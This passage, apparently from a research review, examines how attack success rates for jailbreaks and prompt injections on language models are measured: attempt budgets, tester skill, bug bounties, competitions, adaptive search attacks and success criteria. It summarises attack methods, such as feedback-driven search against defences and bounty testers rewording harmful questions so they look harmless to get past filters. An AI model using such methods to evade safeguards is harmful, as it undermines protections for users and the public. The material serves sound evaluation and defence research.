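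Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repetition alone could rival a sophisticated attack. In comparing jailbreaks, Chu's team had allowed each method about 50 tries per goal but sampled only one response to each plain base prompt. Llama 2 7B Chat had an ASR of 0.31 without an attack and 0.88 with the best jailbreak, while most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain prompt, at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR without an attack was 0.83.

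The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so their order means little. A real judge's false positives also accumulate over 50 samples, and this prompt set contains many harmless requests, which a model may well answer at least once in 50 tries. The original comparison was still unfair, because it set a single sample of the plain prompt against 50 tries with a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an any-of-$K$ rate for a new attack show that it beats $K$ samples of the unmodified request.

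### "Top-1", "best" and "every time"

Two studies can use the same number of attempts and still count differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found the term "Top-1 ASR" in use for two different quantities. Suppose an attacker has a set $\mathbf{T}$ of prompt templates. One quantity is the share of goals for which at least one template works; the other is the success rate of the single best template:

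$$\Pr_{P}\Big[\max_{\tau \in \mathbf{T}} s(L(\tau(P));P) = 1\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\tau \in \mathbf{T}} \Pr_{P}\big[s(L(\tau(P));P) = 1\big].$$

If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0.10.

The second also depends on whether the evaluator picks the best template on the same goals that produce the score. If ten templates each have a true rate of 0.40 and are tested independently on 100 goals, the highest observed rate will be about 0.47 on average, purely by chance. Testing the selected template on new goals removes this bias.

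Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a much stricter rule, under which an attack prompt counts as successful only if all $k$ evaluations return a harmful verdict. They argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. With a perfect judge and a fresh response each time, a prompt that succeeds with probability $p$ passes this rule with probability $p^k$. A prompt that succeeds half the time would pass an all-of-10 rule with probability 0.001, compared with 0.999 for an any-of-10 rule. In their experiments, going from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it is evidence about the judge more than about the attacks.

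### Rankings that change with the budget

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave automated attacks the same number of calls to the target model and recorded the attack success rate (ASR) at every budget up to 100 calls. The table shows the ASR for four of the eight attacks they ranked, averaged over five target models and 100 harmful requests.

| Calls per request | Rewriting and embedding (ReNeLLM) | Tree search (TAP) | Random small changes (Best-of-N) | Revision after each reply (PAIR) |
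|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR ranks last of the eight attacks with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Best-of-N starts well behind TAP, matches it at 30 calls and then overtakes it. ReNeLLM leads at every budget, so some conclusions hold when the budget changes.

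The reversal between TAP and Best-of-N also appears on a single model. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 requests from another prompt set, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100, a gap of only nine requests. The confidence intervals from He and colleagues cover the choice of requests but not the variation from running the attacks again, so Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is less secure than TAP's lead at five.

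The same data imply that the ranking of two models depends on the number of calls allowed. Under Best-of-N, the ASR at 100 calls was 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.0% for the 70B version, which makes the larger model look more robust. Yet the attack needed fewer calls on average against the larger model (23.0, compared with 27.4). This average equals the sum, over budgets from 0 to 99 calls, of the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so the larger model must have had the higher ASR at some smaller budgets. The other prompt set shows the same pattern, with ASRs of 95% for the 8B model and 88% for the 70B model, and averages of 32.8 and 29.6 calls. The gaps at 100 calls are only six and seven requests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

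The attempt budget also changes the measured gap between two models. If every goal has $p = 0.05$ against one model and $p = 0.10$ against another, their ASRs differ by 5 percentage points with one attempt, 25 with ten and less than 1 with 100, when both ASRs are above 99%. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts were enough for an ASR of 100% on Qwen3 8B and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B, so larger budgets could hardly separate them.

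Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in how many calls they make to the language model that writes the attacks. To reach a 60% ASR on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target but an average of 17.5 calls to the attack-writing model. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and 7.1 to the attack-writing model. He and colleagues report the two counts separately because an attacker may have a tight limit on one kind of call but not the other.

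### Predicting a large budget from a small one

An evaluator who has drawn $n$ responses per goal can estimate the any-of-$K$ ASR for every $K$ up to $n$ without further testing. If $c$ of the $n$ responses to a goal were successes, the estimate for that goal is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $K$ responses includes a success. With two successes in 20 responses, the any-of-5 estimate is 0.45.

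Testing one attack on one model with a thousand attempts at each of 159 goals means generating and judging 159,000 responses. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SABER that uses about 100 attempts per goal to predict the result for larger budgets.

Computing $1-(1-\hat p)^N$ from each goal's observed success rate $\hat p$ tends to underestimate the attack success rate (ASR) for a large budget of $N$ attempts. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts has $\hat p = 0$, so its predicted ASR is zero however large $N$ is, even though its true success rate may be higher.

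SABER instead assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, here $u$ and $v$. The evaluator finds the $u$ and $v$ that best explain the number of successes at each goal. Under this distribution, the expected share of goals that survive $N$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(u+v)\,\Gamma(v+N)}{\Gamma(v)\,\Gamma(u+v+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(u+v)}{\Gamma(v)}\,N^{-u},$$

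where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The survivors thus shrink as a power of the budget, and $u$ sets the speed. A small $u$ means that many goals have probabilities close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. The version that usually worked best starts from the measured ASR at $n$ attempts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_N = 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{u}.$$

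With an ASR of 0.70 at 100 attempts and $u = 0.3$, the predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.30 \times 0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.85$.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. When they used 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000, SABER was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the shortcut 77.2%. Nine of SABER's twelve predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points, so a developer who relies on it should expect it to make a model look slightly safer than it is.

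The method assumes that attempts at a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed, which excludes an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. The fitted curve may also change with the attack, model, judge or population of goals. Finally, the Beta distribution assumes that no goal has a success probability of exactly zero, so every predicted ASR approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

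*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack for which this assumption failed. Some goals succeeded on nearly every draw, but many never succeeded in 100 draws, and a single Beta distribution did not fit. The study therefore modeled a separate group of goals with zero probability of success, which puts a ceiling on the ASR however many attempts the attacker makes.

A hundred failed attempts can't show whether a goal is impossible or just rarely achieved. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the attack fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.90, but succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts with probability 0.63. The further a prediction goes beyond the number of attempts made, the more it depends on the assumed distribution of $p$ near zero.

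### The same test, run twice

Repeating an evaluation can also change its result, because the model's output is random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

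Part of the flip rate comes from using three labels. With only two, the average fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which category included partial help. The judge also contributed, since at temperature zero, at least nine of the 81 requests that flipped for one model had five identical responses.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common label over 20 runs 92.5% of the time. At temperature zero, it matched the most common label over five seeds 98.7% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, the match rate was 90.3%. Larsen concludes that evaluators should take several samples per request and use the majority label.

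Whether this is good advice depends on the estimand. One response per request gives an unbiased estimate of the single-attempt ASR, and the flips largely cancel in the average. On a fixed set of $n$ requests, the standard deviation from one run to the next is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

If attacks on a quarter of 876 requests each had an independent 50% chance of success and the rest always gave the same result, the standard deviation of the attack success rate (ASR) between runs would be about 0.8 percentage points. With ten requests, it would be about 8 points. Monteuuis and colleagues used ten prompts, and their ASRs differed between seeds by up to 20 points in most configurations and by 50 in one.

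A majority label can also understate the risk. A model that refuses a request in 11 of 20 runs and complies in nine is labeled "refuse", yet an attacker with five tries would succeed about 95% of the time. In Larsen's data, 454 pairs of a request and a model had at least one compliant answer, and for those pairs the median expected number of tries to get one was two.

### Attackers who retry

Feng, Liu and colleagues defend large attempt budgets by arguing that real attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so a single-attempt ASR understates the danger. This is right if the claim is that a model withstands an attacker with 1,000 tries, because the quantity to estimate is then the ASR that counts a success when any of the 1,000 attempts works.

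The largest budget is not always the most realistic. He and colleagues note that commercial providers limit the number of calls, look for abuse and suspend accounts. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model faces none of these obstacles. Attackers also get the full benefit of 50 tries only if they can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, for example by testing each answer. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for estimating how many of a million ordinary conversations will go wrong.

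A comparison needs to allow the same number of attempts against each model, and that number should suit the claim. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%. Opus 5 did better in both cases, but comparing its 15-attempt rate with Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate would make it look four times worse.

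Readers can't always find results for the same number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety document for Opus 4.8 gives prompt-injection results for several attempt limits, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gives a single score. Readers can rarely calculate the success rate at one limit from the rate at another. For example, Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate was 0.5%. A reader who assumed that attempts were independent could infer only that the 15-attempt rate was between 0.5% and 7.2%.

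## The skill and effort of the attacker

Two attackers can make the same number of attempts at the same goals and get very different results, because one is more skilled or works harder. This applies to human testers and to the programs that evaluators use in their place.

### How much testers differ

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on twelve Anthropic chatbots, which ranged from plain language models to models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The researchers assigned crowdworkers to chatbots at random and did not tell them which one they had.

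About 50 testers (15%) made about 80% of the attacks, so a success rate pooled over attacks mainly reflects those 50 people. If they succeeded in 50% of their attacks and the other 274 testers succeeded in 20% of theirs, the pooled rate would be $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, but the average tester's rate would be 0.25.

The pooled rate is also less precise than the number of testers suggests. If $w_j$ is tester $j$'s share of the attacks, the effective number of testers is $1/\sum_j w_j^2$, which is at most about 77 here. The result therefore depends on who happened to take part at least as much as it would with about 77 equally active testers.

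Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each tester was from the most harmful reply in each conversation, as scored by a model trained on the testers' own choices between replies. They fitted a statistical model that predicted this score from the type and size of the chatbot, the harmfulness of the tester's stated plan, the crowdwork site and a separate term for each tester. These terms, plotted with 95% intervals, showed that some testers were particularly effective and others were not. Models of this kind pull the estimates for testers with few attempts towards the average, so a few lucky attempts don't make a tester look like an expert. The estimates are in units of the harmfulness score, so they can't be read as differences in ASR.

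The main comparisons between chatbots still held after this adjustment. But the analysis treats each tester as equally skilled against every chatbot, so it would not account for someone who was good at attacking plain models and poor at attacking trained ones.

The adjustment also can't account for attacks that nobody in the group tried. In informal tests, Anthropic staff got harmful answers from the model trained on human feedback by asking it to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this type and no attempts to get harmful code, though the chatbots had learned from code. The data could therefore support a fair comparison between chatbots while underrepresenting the attacks that the chatbots were vulnerable to.

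### The mix of testers on a team

Suppose skilled testers succeed in 40% of their attempts against a model and novices in 5%. If skilled testers make a share $q$ of the attempts, the expected score is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.40\,q + 0.05\,(1-q).$$

A team that is 70% skilled scores 0.295 and a team that is 20% skilled scores 0.12 against the same model.

This difference can hide a real improvement. If a new version of the model halves both success rates, to 20% and 2.5%, the stronger team will score 0.1475 against it. A developer who compares this with the 0.12 that the weaker team scored against the old version will conclude that the model has got worse. Separate results for skilled testers and novices would let a reader recalculate both scores for the same mix of testers. With half the attempts from each group, the old version scores 0.225 and the new one 0.1125.

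Using the same team for both models makes the comparison fair, but the ranking may hold only for teams with a similar mix of skill. Suppose the developer of model A has blocked the well-known tricks, so novices succeed 1% of the time against A and 10% against B. Skilled testers know other methods and succeed 50% of the time against A and 30% against B. A team in which 20% of the testers are skilled would succeed 10.8% of the time against A and 14% against B, so A would look safer. If 70% were skilled, the rates would be 35.3% and 24%, and B would look safer.

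Novices' results may also fail to show a difference between two models. With 264 independent attempts on each version, the novices' drop from 5% to 2.5% is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The skilled testers' drop from 40% to 20% is about five standard errors.

### Bug bounties and competitions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic offered to pay outsiders for finding flaws in a set of filters on the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic asked participants for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

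About 800 people applied. A language model graded their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of whom had high grades. Applicants also described themselves as new to jailbreaking, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters. Most of those invited had some experience, and a "non-trivial proportion" were full-time hunters. The researchers estimated that 183 people became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked.

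The experience levels are a rough guide to the skill of the attackers who produced the results. They are self-reported, they measure how much time people spend on this work rather than how well they do it, and they cover everyone invited, though fewer than half became active.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They calibrated the estimate on hours self-reported by 69 participants, and they acknowledge that this may make it too high.

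None of the testers' reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a version of the model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required similar detail, the best tester answered six questions across all their reports. This is good evidence that the system could withstand hobbyists and bounty hunters who each spend a few days on it. It is weaker evidence about a funded team with months to work, and Sharma and colleagues say that their testers represent only some of the possible adversaries.

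For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran an open competition in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing prompt injections against AI agents. For each of five defences, the organisers set the same task with and without the defence, on six models, and did not tell participants which version had the defence.

In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. With a filter called PromptGuard, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.5% to 8.9% on Grok 4. Two of the five defences only filter out suspicious text, which shouldn't make any given attack more likely to work, yet the success rate was higher with them in nine of their twelve comparisons. The most likely explanation is that different people, or the same people at different stages of practice,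 made the two sets of submissions.

Self-selection alone could produce such a result. If 50 skilled testers and 50 novices each make ten attempts on an undefended model, and succeed 40% and 5% of the time respectively, the ASR is 22.5%. Suppose a defence then lowers those rates to 32% and 4%, and the discouraged novices give up after two attempts each. Skilled testers now make 500 of the 600 attempts, and the ASR rises to 27.3%. Per-submission rates from an open competition are therefore poor evidence about whether a defence works, unless the analyst also knows who made the submissions.

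### Pay, practice and time

In 2022, Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of them reused a template, changing only a couple of words each time. Hundreds of such attacks raise the attack success rate if the template works and lower it if it doesn't. In either case, an evaluator learns little more from them than from a few attacks.

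The 2025 competition gave participants 5,000 points for a successful attack, minus one point for each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. Participants who had already beaten a challenge therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter attacks, and each one that failed lowered the success rate per submission.

Testers in the Constitutional Classifiers programme could earn up to $15,000, and qualified for payment on a question once they obtained an answer with half the detail of an unrestricted one. Sharma and colleagues note that a larger incentive might have produced stronger attacks. The payment rule also rewarded testers for satisfying the automated grader. In the most successful reports, testers mostly reworded the questions until they seemed harmless or drew out very long answers that happened to cover many of the grader's points. The researchers concluded that the grading was weaker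 than the filters.

When testers attack several models in turn, practice can make the later models look weaker. Suppose two models are equally robust, but testers succeed 10% of the time in their first week and 15% in their second. If everyone attacks model A in the first week and model B in the second, model B's measured attack success rate will be 50% higher. Fatigue has the opposite effect and may partly cancel the effect of practice, but an evaluator who used only one order can't tell whether it did.

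Testers' experience from before the evaluation is harder to control. A tester who has spent a year attacking one developer's models knows methods that will probably work on that developer's next model. That model will look weaker than an equally robust one from a developer whose models the tester has never attacked. If the claim is about attackers who know the developer's models well, such experience belongs in the test, but a fair comparison then requires testers who know the other model equally well.

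A time limit reduces the number of attempts and can also rule out slow methods. Several participants in Anthropic's bounty approached a harmful question gradually over many turns, and others used language models to help develop attacks. A twenty-minute limit might prevent even an expert from using either approach. The evaluation could then favour a model that resists quick attacks over one that resists slow ones.

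### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

Evaluators can avoid differences between testers by sending every model the same list of attacks, but a fixed list may miss weaknesses that a live attacker would find. In earlier work with a fixed set of prompts, Anthropic researchers found that adding 14 examples of good conversations to a model's input made it much less toxic. But in their 2022 data, crowdworkers, who could respond to what the model said, found the model about as easy to attack with those examples as without. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial.

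Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, took twelve published defences and attacked each with a method they thought likely to defeat it. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but most of the new ASRs were above 90%. The ASR rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign and reached 100% against Circuit Breakers.

One of their attacks is a search program. A language model proposes an attack, receives feedback on how the target responded, and revises the more promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this program with a fixed attack template on 80 scenarios, for two of the four models they tested.

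| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

Against the template, GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly robust with or without a defence, so a developer who used only the template could not have learned whether any defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON and PIGuard look equally good against the template, but the search attack beat MELON considerably more often than PIGuard.

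Adaptation doesn't account for the whole jump, because the search attack also had far more attempts. It didn't need an enormous number of them against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, where half of its successes took at most 13 queries. The median against GPT-5 Mini was 58. Separating the effect of adaptation from that of extra attempts would require testing a fixed set of attacks with the same number of queries.

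The results of the automated search also contain error. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% without it. The choice of 80 scenarios can't explain a gap of 28 points. However, the search program ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. Repeated runs would show whether Spotlighting helped or the search happened to find fewer successful attacks against it.

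The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the score. The search attack had an ASR of 76% against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence, and 95% when the researchers gave it full knowledge of how MELON works. The attacker they trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of each defence's paper. It did badly against one defence at first, then improved sharply within a few rounds once it found a partial success to build on. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they would have reported that the defence held.

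Adapting the attack to each target removes one bias but can introduce another. If researchers work for a week on one defence and an afternoon on the next, the ASRs partly reflect their effort. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, and don't use them to rank the defences. They aimed to show that each defence could be broken, which doesn't require equal effort.

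The same problem arises when researchers compare a new attack with an old one. GCG, a well-known method that searches for a short string of characters to add to the prompt, needs extensive tuning and makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers who test their own defences usually run such methods without adapting them. A new attack that its inventors tuned on the target tends to beat a rival with default settings, even if the two would perform equally well after equal work.

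An attack adapted to one system is no longer adapted when someone reuses it on another. Sharma's team replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts on other versions of the system, and only about 14% succeeded even against Claude with ordinary safety training and no filters. On another set of attacks, 86% succeeded against a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without filters. The team had removed from that set any attacks that failed even against a model without safety training. The topics and grading also differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Sharma and colleagues think the first figure is low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. Even fewer of the replayed prompts succeeded against improved filters that the team built, but they caution that no tester had targeted those filters.

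### The model that writes the attacks

Many automated attacks use a language model as the attacker, and scores vary with the choice of attacker model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, drawn from 22 attacker models and 29 targets. They used four attack methods and 50 harmful requests, and allowed up to 25 attempts per request.

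The attacker models were first fine-tuned to remove their safety training, because models with such training often refuse to write attacks. Without this step, a low attack success rate could result from the attacker's refusals rather than the target's resistance.

They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average ASR rose almost in a straight line with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were generally harder to attack. To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ as

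$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

and fitted a line for each target:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + c.$$

The median line across targets, excluding four that fitted poorly, had $k = 1.73$ and $c = -0.79$. On this line, a target that scores 0.60 on the exam has an ASR of about 10% if the attacker scores 0.40, 31% if the attacker also scores 0.60, and 60% if the attacker scores 0.75. Two evaluators using the same attack method and number of attempts could therefore report ASRs of 10% and 60% for the same model.

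The attacker's skill can also distort comparisons between attack methods. With the same number of queries, a multi-turn method called Crescendo did worse overall than two older methods, PAIR and TAP, although it did better on some of the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. A reader who compared the original papers would have credited the method with results that were partly due to GPT-4's skill.

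Attack programs often contain a second language model, the adviser, that rates the attempts and gives feedback. The researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and several different advisers. The ASR barely changed when all 25 attempts counted. When only the adviser's top-rated attempt counted, stronger advisers gave higher ASRs because they picked better attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt should therefore report the adviser model as well as the attacker.

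A fixed attacker also becomes a worse test as targets improve. On the median line, an attacker that scores 0.60 has an ASR of 31% against a target that scores 0.60, 17% against one that scores 0.70 and 8% against one that scores 0.80. The drop is real for that attacker, but people who want to misuse newer models will also have newer models to write their attacks. If the attacker improves in step with the target, the predicted ASR stays at 31%. A benchmark that keeps the same attacker for years may therefore show a steady gain in safety even though real attackers succeed as often as before.

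Capability doesn't fully explain robustness, since three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much more robust than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refuse too readily in general and that Llama 3 8B may have been trained on similar attacks. Later Llama models were about as robust as their scores predicted.

The exam score is a rough substitute for attacking skill. Attackers' ASRs correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. This might mean that persuasion matters, though stronger models do better in nearly every subject. A small model trained specifically to write attacks could beat the ASR predicted from its exam score by a wide margin.

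### Why human and automated scores are hard to compare

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. They represent the human attacker with a fixed exam score of 0.898. The forecast therefore depends on how well an academic exam measures a person's ability to attack a model. It also treats that ability as constant, even though human attackers can use new models as assistants, as some of Anthropic's bounty hunters did.

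Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with a search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while the humans had an attack success rate of 100%. The comparison depends heavily on the method of counting, since the human figure counts a scenario as a success if at least one person succeeded.

That figure counts a scenario as beaten if any of up to several hundred people succeeded, whereas the program had one run. If 100 novices each had an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that people are better attackers than the program. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved the program's score considerably.

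Comparing the program with individuals gives a closer result. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them had an ASR of 75%, equivalent to about two more successful scenarios than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. These three are a small sample, and an unusual one because they chose to attempt everything. They also didn't spend the same effort on each scenario.

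Success rates per attempt are also a poor way to compare human and automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues point out that most submissions to an open competition may come from beginners, or from people who send the same text repeatedly, so the average understates what a good human attacker can do. A person also takes much longer over each attempt than a program does, so a program that needs 300 queries may still finish before a person who needs ten. A fair comparison has to hold some resource equal, such as money, hours or queries, and which attacker does better may depend on the resource the evaluator chooses.

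### The average attacker and the strongest attacker

Security researchers may object that differences between testers don't matter because only the best attacker does. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how well it holds up against the strongest attacker who knows about it and has ample computing power. Panfilov and colleagues measure a target's vulnerability by the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attacker achieved, since one strong attacker is enough to breach a system.

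The argument is strongest when attackers can share their methods. In the Constitutional Classifiers work, Anthropic was worried about non-experts who might get expert help from a model. A novice doesn't need to invent a jailbreak if an expert has published one, so testing the model with novices who work alone would understate the danger from novices.

Some questions do concern the average attacker, however. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a model, of whom 100 are skilled, and the success rates are again 40% and 5%. The skilled users succeed 40 times and the novices 495 times. If each success does about the same harm, for example by producing an abusive message, a developer can prevent most of the harm by reducing the novices' success rate, without stopping any skilled users. If one success by a skilled user could cause a catastrophe, the skilled users' 40 successes matter more. The choice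 between the average and the strongest attacker therefore depends on whether a few successes could cause most of the harm and on how easily methods spread.

The two measures can differ greatly for the same system. In the 2025 competition, the success rate of submissions against GPT-5 with one of the filters rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that participants defeated every challenge. The success criterion may explain part of the gap, since the competition also required the agent to finish the user's own task and the main results did not. But even if only one attempt in several thousand succeeds, a determined group can get past the defense.

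When weak testers produce a low attack success rate, their lack of skill contaminates any comparison with a model that stronger testers attacked. The low rate also underrepresents the construct if the claim is about expert attackers. Statistical adjustment cannot fix the underrepresentation, because a 5% success rate among novices is compatible with 10% or 60% among experts. A high success rate from weak testers is more informative, because if novices succeed half the time, experts can presumably do at least as well.

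When an evaluation reports only its best tester's score, luck inflates that score, as it does for the best of several templates, and more so in a larger team. Two such scores are therefore comparable only if the teams were similar in size and quality. The best tester may also be much weaker than the best attacker outside the evaluation.

A strong attacker, like a large attempt budget, can also push the ASR so high that it no longer separates models. Without a defence, the search program reached 100% on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The number of queries needed for a first success may still differ in such cases, but here the medians were 13 and 14. The median for GPT-5 Mini was 58, but it leaves out the quarter of scenarios in which the program never succeeded, so it understates how much harder that model was to attack.

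## The definition of a successful attack

An evaluator has to define success before counting successful attacks. The loosest criterion in use is non-refusal, under which an attack succeeds whenever the model doesn't refuse. A compliance criterion requires the model to do what the base prompt asked, and a harm criterion requires an output that could plausibly hurt someone.

### Non-refusal, compliance and harm

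The same response can meet one of these criteria and fail another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. The attack succeeds under non-refusal because the model hasn't refused, but it fails under harm because nobody would believe the story. Compliance is debatable, since an absurd headline is arguably still fake news. In another example, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce, so the attack succeeded only under non-refusal.

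If every harmful response complies with the request, and no compliant response is a refusal, then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{not refused}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{not refused}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{complies}).$$

Suppose model A fails to refuse 40% of attacks, complies in half of those cases, and half of its compliant answers are harmful. Its ASR is 0.40 if success means non-refusal and 0.10 if success means a harmful answer. Model B fails to refuse 25% of attacks, complies in 90% of those cases, and 80% of its compliant answers are harmful, so its ASRs are 0.25 and 0.18. Model A therefore looks weaker than B under the non-refusal definition but stronger under the harm definition. Real responses don't always fit this calculation, since a model may open with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway.

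The right criterion depends on the claim. A developer testing whether refusal training works can use compliance, because a model that tries to help build a bomb has failed even if its instructions are useless. A claim about danger to the public needs the harm criterion. Under that criterion, a weak model may get a low ASR only because it can't write working instructions. That inability is relevant to how dangerous the model is, but it is construct-irrelevant easiness if the score is used to judge refusal training.

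Non-refusal is attractive mainly because a program can check it easily, by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The widely used list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", so a fully harmful answer containing either one counts as a refusal.

### Where researchers get their definitions

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models, selected from 433 search results. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 relied on an existing judge model for one, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined these approaches.

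The judge therefore often determines what counts as a successful attack. Of the reviewed papers, 39 used a safety classifier, 35 a language model with a judging prompt, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, often in combination. One judging prompt contains only a request for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while others contain a long list of rules.

Borrowing a definition can make two studies easier to compare, but it causes trouble when the definition doesn't fit the new claim or when readers can't tell what the definition was. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy is meaningless without a stated criterion, because accuracy means agreement with that criterion.

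The review covers papers from major conferences and archives up to June 2025 that describe their work as red teaming. It does not include industry reports or many jailbreak studies, so its counts may not hold for the whole field.

### Eight judges on the same responses

To find out how much the judge matters, Wan and colleagues had eight judges evaluate the same 2,080 responses. They generated the responses by attacking Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with all 520 AdvBench prompts, once with GCG and once with a method that disables refusal inside the model.

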